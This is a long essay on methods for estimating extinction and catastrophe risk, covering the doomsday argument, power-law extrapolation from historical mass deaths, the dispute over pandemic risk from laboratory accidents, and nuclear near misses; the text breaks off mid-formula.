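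Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% formula gave correct bounds on the remaining time in office for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided, assuming that no leader still in office serves past the age of 100. This is a good result, but it shows that the formula works on average across a large group whose members' terms nearly all ended. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that Gott's rule contains "a grain of truth" but denies that it can predict durations universally. For a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday, the rule gives between 1.3 and 1,950 more years. Nobody who knows how long people live would use that interval, and a forecaster who knows something about extinction rates has a similar reason to use more information than humanity's age.

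### A random place in the birth order

The cosmologist Brandon Carter had already devised a version that counts people instead of years, and the philosopher John Leslie became its main defender. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, points out that roughly one in ten humans ever born is alive today. If humanity died out soon, our position in the birth order would be fairly ordinary, but if it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million would have lived when we did.

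Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, sets the argument out as a Bayesian update, although he rejects it. Let N be the number of humans who will ever be born, and r your own birth rank, so that r = 1 for the first human. If you could equally well have been any of the N humans, then

P(rank = r | N) = 1/N if N ≥ r, and 0 otherwise.

Neal takes r to be 60 billion and considers two possibilities. Humanity either destroys itself soon, after 100 billion births in all, or colonises the galaxy and reaches 100 trillion births. Suppose you initially think these equally likely. Your actual rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 100 billion, so the odds on colonisation fall from 1:1 to 1:1,000.

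These numbers describe a change in belief, so the final probability depends on the initial one. Someone who initially gave colonisation a 99% chance would end with about 9% instead of 0.1%. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, likewise says that the argument gives a reason to raise an existing estimate of the probability of doom but does not supply that estimate.

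The review also questions the comparison with a lottery. Suppose an urn contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls and you draw number 3. The draw favours the 10-ball urn by a factor of ten, but only if every ball in the urn had an equal chance of selection and number 3 was certain to be in the smaller urn. If the smaller urn could hold any 10 of the 100 balls, drawing number 3 would not favour either urn. Nobody drew us at random from all past and future humans, and it isn't obvious that any of us could have been born at another time.

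We cannot be typical in both time and birth order. As the London Review of Books explains, a person chosen by picking a random moment is likely to live when the population is small, while a person chosen at random from all births is likely to live when it is large. The choice between them greatly changes the estimated risk. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) estimates about 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year in future, or 14 billion per century. With births in place of years, the formula m/(n+m) gives 14/114, or about 12%, for the next century, compared with 0.05% in Gott's version, which uses years.

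A common way to block the argument is to assume that you were more likely to exist if more people exist, which Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption. In Neal's example, it multiplies the odds on colonisation by 1,000, which exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank. An awkward consequence is that anyone who accepts the assumption must consider a theory with a trillion times as many observers to be a trillion times as likely, before making any astronomical observations.

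Neal reaches the same cancellation by a different method. He updates on the existence of someone with exactly his memories, including his knowledge of his birth rank. The chance of such a person existing at rank r is the same however many people come later, so the total remains as uncertain as before. This method also favours theories with many observers, which Neal argues is reasonable when the theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers occur. Simpson replies that a universe with many observers could just as well contain many small civilisations as a few large ones, so a preference for more observers overall would provide little evidence about how many people Earth will produce.

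### Where the class begins and ends

Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption must still decide which observers to include. The table applies Gott's rule to three classes. The class of people who understand probability starts in 1654, the traditional date of the letters between Pascal and Fermat that began probability theory.

| Class | Age in years | 95% interval for remaining years | Chance of ending within a century |
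|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 51,000 to 78 million | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 0.05% |
| People who understand probability | 372 | 10 to 14,500 | 21% |

Birth ranks move in a similar way. If A is the number of other beings we add to the class, and it is the same whether or not humans colonise the galaxy, then the update multiplies the odds on colonisation by

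(10¹¹ + A) / (10¹⁴ + A)

Neal imagines that archaeologists discover an extra 100 billion ancient inhabitants of China, which would improve the odds from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. Adding 900 billion earlier hominins would improve them to about 1 in 100. Neal asks whether the class should include extinct species of *Homo*, or gorillas and chimpanzees, and whether the answer should depend on research into apes' ability to learn language. He writes that such choices could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten.

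The argument's conclusion also depends on which future beings belong to the class. Suppose our descendants will colonise the galaxy only after implanting computers in their brains. If these people belong to the class, our early birth rank counts against colonisation. If they don't, the class could end without anyone dying, and the argument may not count against colonisation. Bostrom discussed a related case with the economist Robin Hanson in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*. If biological and "postbiological" minds share a class, your being biological suggests that postbiological minds will not vastly outnumber biological ones. Bostrom called the question of whether they share a class "a deep problem".

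Neal's most damaging example uses a reference class of intellectual communities instead of individuals. The world had many separate communities in the past, has one now, and would have many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation that colonised the galaxy would probably remain in contact and so count as one community. If we treat our community as a random member of this class, we should think colonisation more likely, which reverses the conclusion reached with individuals.

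Bostrom compares the choice of class to the choice of a prior, which most Bayesians accept as partly subjective. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of who counts as "one of us" expresses at most an ethical judgement. If someone excludes people with brain implants from humanity, we learn about their values but not about the prospects for space travel. Neal seems right, though supporters could answer the objection by showing that all reasonable classes lead to the same forecast, or that the question being asked determines the class.

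### Ranking people by latitude

Simpson defends the argument by saying that many classes are valid and each gives a reasonable estimate of its own total. His example ranks people by how far north they were born. Simpson was born at about 56°N and can count himself among Scots, Britons, Europeans or all humans. Within each group, the number born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. The estimates differ because the groups differ, and nobody needs to choose between them.

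He adds that we should not choose a boundary just because it is close. Few people live between Simpson's birthplace and a nearby landmark to the south, but that is no reason to think few live to the north. Similarly, he rejects forecasts of imminent doom based on the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons. We can see the boundaries we recently crossed but not the ones we will narrowly miss, so using recent boundaries makes the future look too short.

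This restriction would exclude the last row of the table, and it is a good reason to distrust any estimate that starts the record in 1945. But the origin of *Homo sapiens* is also a boundary chosen in hindsight, and Simpson gives no test of how old a boundary must be. Leslie also worried about this, and in a passage that Hanson quotes, he considers the complaint that starting the class at the split from the Neanderthals is almost like counting only people born no earlier than oneself.

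The comparison with latitude fails when applied to the risk of extinction. Scots born north of Simpson and Europeans born north of him are different sets of people, so estimates of their numbers can both be right. But *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of *Homo*, so unless a new species arises, future members of the species and of the genus will be the same people, and both classes will end on the same day. Gott's rule nevertheless gives that event a 0.05% chance within a century when applied to the species and 0.005% when applied to the genus. Simpson's reply reconciles the estimates of total numbers but doesn't resolve this tenfold difference in probability.

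Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a more formal defence. They imagine a woman who knows her birth rank, and run one doomsday analysis for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus. The evidence favours small totals in both cases. The two results differ by a factor that depends on our species' share of the genus, which they treat as another unknown. They conclude that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive result, provided the class is at least as large as the group in question. Broader classes give higher birth ranks and more optimistic forecasts, but those forecasts apply only to the broader class.

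The minimum size is useful because it prevents anyone from estimating the future of *Homo sapiens* from the class of probability theorists, but it sets no maximum. Brewer and colleagues accept that the extra factor matters if we want to know the human total, which determines when humans die out. The other species of *Homo* are extinct, so their number is fixed and our share of the genus will grow for as long as we last. We therefore can't set that share aside as a separate unknown. There is also no reason to stop at the genus, and Brewer and colleagues mention extending the class to all mammals or all animals. If we added 100 trillion other mammals in Neal's example, the update would only halve the odds on colonisation, instead of dividing them by 1,000.

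Neal also objects that the same reasoning misleads people in unusual positions. He imagines a Himalayan village of 100 people who learn that they live at a higher altitude than anyone else, and who think the world population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. By doomsday reasoning, their "altitude rank" should make them a thousand times more confident in the smaller figure than in the larger one, which is badly wrong. Simpson replies to such cases that a method that is right for 98% of people must be wrong for the other 2%, and that these villagers are among the 2%. This is a fair answer about the villagers, but it assumes we have already settled which people to count.

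### Leslie's estimate and others

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie says he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. He based this "guesstimate" on a survey of dangers, including nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway warming, new diseases and intelligent computers. The doomsday argument then led him to raise his estimate to 40%.

His book of the same year, *The End of the World*, is slightly more hopeful. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) quotes its estimate that humanity's chance of surviving five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30% risk. The reviewer complained that Leslie examined many dangers but never combined their probabilities as an actuary would.

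An increase from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of extinction by about eight, far less than the factor of 1,000 in Neal's example, which would raise Leslie's 5% to 98%. The philosopher Quentin Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports Leslie's private explanation that he stopped at 30% because the universe may well be indeterministic. If the future is still open, there may not yet be a fixed total number of humans for our birth rank to be evidence about. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, again allows for this and concludes that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. His 30% figure therefore depends on his own survey of the dangers and on an update whose size was also a matter of judgement.

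Simpson estimates a yearly risk of 0.2%, a 13% chance of extinction by 2100, and an even chance that humanity lasts another 700 years or so. The 700 years is how long it would take for another 100 billion people to be born at the present birth rate. If birth rates fell, the same argument would allow a much longer future.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) compares published estimates of this kind. The lowest it cites is Gott's, a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years. The highest is 20% within a century, which it attributes to Simpson, although his yearly rate compounds to about 18%. Gott's formula gives a risk of 0.05% per century, and Simpson's rate is about 360 times that. Leslie's estimate of 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century if the risk is steady. Beard, Rowe and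 Fox rate such analytical methods "Very Low" for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but think they might help set a prior where other evidence is scarce. A forecaster would first have to decide whether to count years or births, and that choice accounts for most of the difference between Gott's and Simpson's estimates.

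## Past mass deaths and laboratory accidents as a guide to extreme pandemics

For disease, forecasters have more specific evidence than humanity's age or the number of people born so far. Historians have rough death tolls for the worst plagues, famines and wars of the past two thousand years, and health agencies have counted laboratory workers who caught the diseases they were studying. Neither record contains an extinction, so forecasters must extrapolate from recorded events to a much worse one. They usually do this for mass deaths by fitting a curve to the known events and extending it, and for laboratory accidents they multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead from one infected worker to a pandemic.

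### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and 11 of those happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% per year.

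*Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt's draft of the same essay, lists all 17 events. The 11 since 1500 are six famines, three epidemics and two wars. The largest of these is the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity, followed by the 1918 influenza at 2.2%. The only two events on the list that killed more than 10% were plagues, the Black Death (27%) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15%).

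Steinhardt estimates the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% per year. Because no event after 1500 was that large, he relied on the trend among smaller ones. He observed that events that killed more than 1% become rarer roughly in proportion to their size, and used that trend to estimate the rate at 10%. Other simple methods give similar answers. Counting two such plagues in the nearly 1,500 years since the Plague of Justinian began gives 0.13% per year, and applying Laplace's rule to 526 years without one gives 0.19%.

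The count depends on how Steinhardt defined the class. His ten-year limit excludes the Mongol conquests, which killed 9.3% of humanity over two centuries, and the European colonisation of the Americas, which killed 5.2%. The death tolls are also uncertain. The draft gives 70 million for the Second World War in one table and 91 million in another. Steinhardt notes that catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer, so he suspects the increase appears because historians know more about recent events.

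Simulations and historical counts give similar rates for moderately severe pandemics. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023) uses simulations to estimate a 2–3% chance per year of an event as deadly as COVID-19. Steinhardt counts about 0.11 events per year since 1500 that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. If epidemics made up the same share of these events as of his full list (15 of 85), such epidemics occurred at a rate of about 2% per year. Estimates are much more uncertain for pandemics far worse than any on record.

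### Extending the curve to everyone

Steinhardt's trend is a power law, which has the form

R(r) = C × r^(−α)

where R(r) is the yearly rate of events that kill at least a fraction r of humanity, and C is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Steinhardt's two rates imply an exponent of 1, because raising the threshold tenfold, from 1% to 10%, cuts the rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%. If the same law held all the way up, raising the threshold tenfold again, to 100%, would give 0.02% per year, or about 2% per century. If the exponent were 1.5 beyond the 10% point, the rate at 100% would be 0.2% × 10^(−1.5), or about 0.006% per year.

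The data are too sparse to determine which exponent is right. A rate of 0.2% per year amounts to about one event since 1500, so the slope between 1% and 10% depends on whether a single event happened to occur. Under the statistical rule of three, yearly rates up to about 3/n remain plausible after n years without an event, because any higher rate would make such a record less than 5% likely. For 526 years the limit is 0.57% per year, nearly three times Steinhardt's figure, and the true rate could be far lower.

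Another approach is to fit the exponent to the individual events on Steinhardt's list. The standard estimate, which is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(r/1%) over those events, is 1.36 for all 17 events and 2.66 for the 11 since 1500. The table applies each exponent to a starting rate of 2% per year at the 1% threshold, except in the second row, which changes slope at 10%.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Rate at 100% of humanity, per year | Per century |
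|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rates at 1% and 10% | 1 | 0.02% | 2% |
| The same, but steeper above 10% | 1.5 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| All 17 events | 1.36 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| The 11 events since 1500 | 2.66 | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

Including the events before 1500 raises the estimated risk about 400-fold, mostly because of the two great plagues. Without those two, the exponent for the full list would be 2.3. A forecaster who distrusts medieval death tolls, or who thinks modern medicine has made them irrelevant, therefore gets a far lower estimate than one who includes them.

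A power law also cannot hold for death tolls up to the size of the population, because it has no maximum. With an exponent of 1, half of the events predicted to kill at least 100% of humanity would kill more than 200%. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that a disease could cause extinction only if it reached remote populations, overcame rare genetic resistance and defeated every countermeasure. However, a pandemic that initially killed most people could still lead to extinction if it destroyed the societies that the survivors depended on.

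At a threshold of 0.1%, the power law implies 20% per year, but Steinhardt finds about 8%. He suggests that records of smaller events may be incomplete, or that the sizes follow a log-normal distribution instead. Very large events are rarer under a log-normal distribution than under a power law, so the second explanation would lower the estimate at 100%.

Humanity's long survival provides a rough check on these estimates. The highest, 0.02% per year (1 in 5,000), is well above the limit of 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived for natural extinction risk. A single power law starting from 2% per year would need an exponent of at least 1.2 to stay below that limit. But famines, wars and epidemics on this scale depend on farming and dense settlement, which are recent. If the rate had been 1 in 5,000 for only the past 10,000 years, humanity would have had about a 14% chance of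 surviving that period, so its survival is evidence against the highest estimate but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether past rates still apply

Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than earlier analyses suggest. Those analyses took the near absence of such pandemics from history as evidence that they are rare. Manheim objects that selection biases affect the historical data and that the risk has changed over time.

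An observation selection effect may bias the historical record, because people can only look back on a past that humanity survived. If Thomas is right that this effect, known as the anthropic shadow, creates no bias, this part of the objection is weak. Gaps in the records are still a problem, as Steinhardt's uneven counts show.

The possibility that the risk has changed over time is harder to dismiss, and it isn't clear whether it has risen or fallen. Air travel spreads infections faster, while vaccines and sanitation limit the damage. The World Health Organization states that epidemics are becoming more frequent and spreading faster, but *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* calls this claim "poorly founded". Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found no significant change in the rate of catastrophes, though a modest change would be hard to detect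 with so few events. Between the first and second halves of the twentieth century, the number of events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity fell from nine to one for famines and from five to one for wars, but only from two to one for epidemics, and COVID-19 has occurred since. Forecasters therefore have less reason to expect the calm since 1950 to continue for disease than for famine.

The answer also changes if the reference class is separate populations instead of the whole world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe Native American peoples who were exposed to European diseases for the first time, often to several at once. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. Disease also wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. These cases show that near-total loss is possible in a population without immunity. An engineered disease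 could be new to everyone, so these cases may resemble it more closely than the Black Death does. But they don't show how often such a disease would appear, and each affected a small population in a limited area.

### Extrapolating from biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use power laws to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. Earlier researchers had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which means that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

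(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack per year and that a tenth of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 0.014% per century.

The estimate for biological warfare uses a power-law exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. With that exponent, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of wars that large, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 0.005% per century.

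These curves extend much further beyond the data than Steinhardt's. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. Five billion deaths is a billion times as many, whereas going from 1% to 100% of humanity is only a hundredfold increase. Over that range, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the estimate by a factor of about nine. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, is weak evidence for a curve of deaths because the attack used a chemical weapon and nearly all the casualties survived.

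Millett and Snyder-Beattie call such calculations "simple toy models" and say the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They are mainly concerned that past attacks don't reflect future technology, which might let far more people build advanced biological weapons. Forecasters who try to allow for this give much higher numbers. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants' median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports Ord's estimate of a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years. That is about 200 times the figure from the terrorism curve, and the difference comes mostly from judgements about technology, for which the record of attacks has no data.

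### Two estimates from one accident record

Laboratory accidents are better documented than biological attacks, but the records have led to even wider disagreement. In the early 2010s a few laboratories, including that of the virologist Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, studied modified bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an estimate of the risk that an accident would start a pandemic. They multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. Forecasters use a similar chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that a nuclear crisis leads to nuclear war.

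Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the infection rate from US reports of accidents between 2004 and 2010 involving "select agents", a group of dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates closely. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of uncontrolled spread between 5% and 60%, based on a detailed simulation that gave 10–20% and on simpler models with a wider range. Multiplying the infection rate by the chance of spread gives a risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

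They give a second estimate, based on biosafety level 3 laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Staff there had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one per hundred years of full-time work. Using the same range for the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, this gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

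*Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier's 2015 reply, estimates the infection risk for his own laboratory, which ten people could enter. It starts from the same select-agent reports but counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none in seven years. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, making 70,000 person-years, so Fouchier takes the rate to be below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then lowers it to 1 in 10 million to account for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and two-person rule, as well as vaccination and antiviral drugs given after any possible exposure. For the whole laboratory, this is 1 in a million per year.

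For the second step he starts from the same 5–60% and again reduces it, because a vaccinated and treated worker should release less virus, quarantine should limit the worker to one contact at most, and a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well in humans. This leaves a chance of spread between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Together, the two steps give a probability for the whole laboratory of between 2.5 × 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year. Fouchier expresses the higher figure as less than one such event in 33 billion years.

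### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby drew from the select-agent reports. Beard and colleagues cite this gap as an example of how widely two users of the same simple model can disagree. The table breaks the gap into separate factors.

| Step | Reason for Fouchier's lower figure | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Upper limit of one viral infection, instead of four infections of any kind | 4 |
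| Infection | 10 people in the laboratory, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Infection | Extra containment and training | 10 |
| Infection | Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Infection | Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 |
| Spread | Less virus released by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 |
| Spread | Quarantine | 100 |
| Spread | Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 |

The infection factors multiply to about 2,000 and the spread factors to 20,000, so most of the gap comes from the second step. The choice of accident record explains only a small part. Dropping the bacterial infections and adjusting for the size of the laboratory lowers the estimate about 14-fold. Dividing by three round numbers for safety measures (10, 100 and 100) lowers it by another factor of 100,000.

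How much of the gap comes from the infection step and how much from the spread step depends on which of Lipsitch and Inglesby's two records we use. Their second record gives a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which is 100,000 times Fouchier's figure per person. With this record, the infection step contributes more than the spread step, and the total gap is a factor of about 2 billion. The units explain part of the difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* points out that people with permission to enter a laboratory may spend very different amounts of time there.

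### The replies

In the same reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby object to counting only viral infections. They know of no evidence that laboratories working with bacteria have more accidents than those working with viruses. Fouchier also removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of bacterial work in the total, which understates the rate. The total years of work cover laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4, because nobody had published figures for level 3 alone, so Lipsitch and Inglesby meant even their own 0.2% as a lower limit.

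They add that zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 3/2,044, or 0.15% per year, close to their original 0.2%. The limit would be higher if the total included only years of level 3 work on viruses. Confirming Fouchier's estimate of 1 infection in a million laboratory-years by observation would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection. His figure therefore depends much more on the assumed effects of safety measures than on the accident record.

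Fouchier also cites the safety record of research closer to his own. No laboratory had recorded an infected worker in ten years of influenza transmission studies, and he says that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. Some researchers believe that the 1977 influenza epidemic began with a laboratory accident, but Fouchier replies that its origin is unknown and that laboratories then had only limited containment. Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute the general claim of safety by citing infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. They add that reporting is usually poor, and that earlier researchers had singled out the Netherlands for inadequate monitoring.

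Their objections to the safety factors matter more, because these factors account for most of the gap. They call the factor of 10 for extra containment arbitrary. The 0.2% rate already includes many workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it again for those measures counts the same protection twice. They estimate from clinical data that antiviral drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, far less than the factor of 100 that Fouchier uses. They also find no data to support the second factor of 100, which Fouchier applies for quarantine.

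Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, and the chance that an unnoticed infection spreads is 2.5%, half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The chance of spread is then at least 0.125% for each infection, about 500 times Fouchier's lowest figure, even if quarantine and treatment work perfectly in the other 19 cases. Multiplying the benefits of several safety measures gives the right answer only if the measures fail independently, but an unnoticed infection disables both drugs and quarantine.

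Accidents can also happen outside the laboratory that takes special precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless or uncontaminated. Workers who received such material would have no reason to take the precautions used in Rotterdam. Fouchier called his assumptions conservative, but Lipsitch and Inglesby call them "anticonservative".

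Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected to the focus on one laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculates the chance of at least one infection escaping into the community from n laboratories over y years as

E = 1 − (1 − P)^(yn)

where P is the yearly chance for one laboratory. For 30 laboratories over ten years, the select-agent rate of 0.2% gives a 45% chance. A rate ten times lower gives 5.8%, and Fouchier's 1 in a million gives 0.03%. If 10% of escaped infections caused a pandemic, even that last figure would mean a 3 in 100,000 chance of one over the decade.

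Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, says that just over a handful of laboratories do this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz gives no reason for using 10% instead of Fouchier's figure of about 1 in 100,000. But he accepts Lipsitch and Inglesby's points that the factor of 10 is an assumption that needs further study, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures cannot stop someone from stealing a virus and releasing it. He doesn't change his estimate, although a deliberate release would bypass most of the precautions it relies on.

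A well-run laboratory with sealed cabinets is probably safer than the average laboratory in the US reports, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for Rotterdam. They listed extra containment and poor spread in humans among the reasons their estimate might be too high. But nothing in the accident record supports reducing it by a factor of 40 million.

### From a laboratory pandemic to extinction

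The US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks of this research in more detail. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, its report estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic from a US laboratory accident as between 0.002% and 0.1%. Klotz used Gryphon's numbers to make another estimate for ten laboratories studying bird flu strains that spread through the air between mammals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) gives the result as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ over ten years. For a single laboratory, this is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and about 6,000 times higher than the top of Fouchier's. Two Gryphon employees, Ritterson and Casagrande, later published *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017),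 which calls for more basic research into laboratory accidents.

All these figures are for a pandemic, which humanity would very probably survive. To estimate existential risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie double Gryphon's range to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, which gives at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or 0.008% per century.

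They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and "excessively conservative". If it were 1 in 100, the upper estimate would be about 0.8% per century. Better accident reports could narrow the estimates of infection and perhaps of spread, but they would not reveal how often a pandemic leads to extinction.

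## Nuclear near misses and the years without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have a longer record than engineered diseases, but forecasters face a similar gap. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and it ended in 1945. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) divides that one war by the 72 years of the nuclear age to get a rate of about 1.4% a year, which it describes as a poor guide. The United States used the bomb when no other country had one, so nobody could retaliate, and those conditions will not return.

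Without the 1945 case, the record contains no events, so it rules out only high rates. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads. If the yearly risk were 10%, the chance of 71 years without nuclear war would be less than 1 in 1,700. But as with extinction, the record is too short to distinguish well between lower risks. It is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%.

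The long absence of a world war may not need a special explanation. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a model with a constant risk of war to the wars between 1823 and 2003. Most of the model's simulated histories contain a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The model also gives a 43% chance that any 100-year period includes a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

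Forecasters can learn little from the number of years without nuclear war alone, so they turn to near misses, which are incidents that could have led to nuclear war but did not. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has landed on tails, but a near miss is like a coin that teeters on its edge before it falls, which is more worrying than one that lands flat.

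### Three incidents and a list of sixty

On 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer. The system displayed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Officials held a threat assessment conference, but ended it after six minutes because neither radar nor satellites showed any missiles.

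On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile on its way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and did not tell his superiors. He was right, as the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

The third case, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, is harder to interpret. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days. In one account, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo deliberately. Sources disagree about whether the officers could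 have fired it without orders from Moscow.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents between 1945 and January 2018 and sorted them into 14 routes to nuclear war, two of which have no incidents. The list includes the Second World War itself, crises over Berlin and Taiwan, false alarms, accidents with bombs, and an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that doesn't exist. Baum and colleagues expect they found a larger share of American incidents than of others, since the United States is relatively open about its history.

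Baum and colleagues did not calculate a probability from the list because doing so "would require considerable guesswork". A forecaster would have to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study that concludes many incidents came quite close and a 2017 study that concludes none since the Second World War did.

More incidents have occurred since. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites a 2022 US estimate of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. It also lists the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone attacks between nuclear-armed states.

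### From a crisis or a false alarm to war

In 2008 Hellman proposed a chain of steps by which a crisis like that of 1962 could lead to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The yearly rate of such wars is

rate of triggering events × P(crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war)

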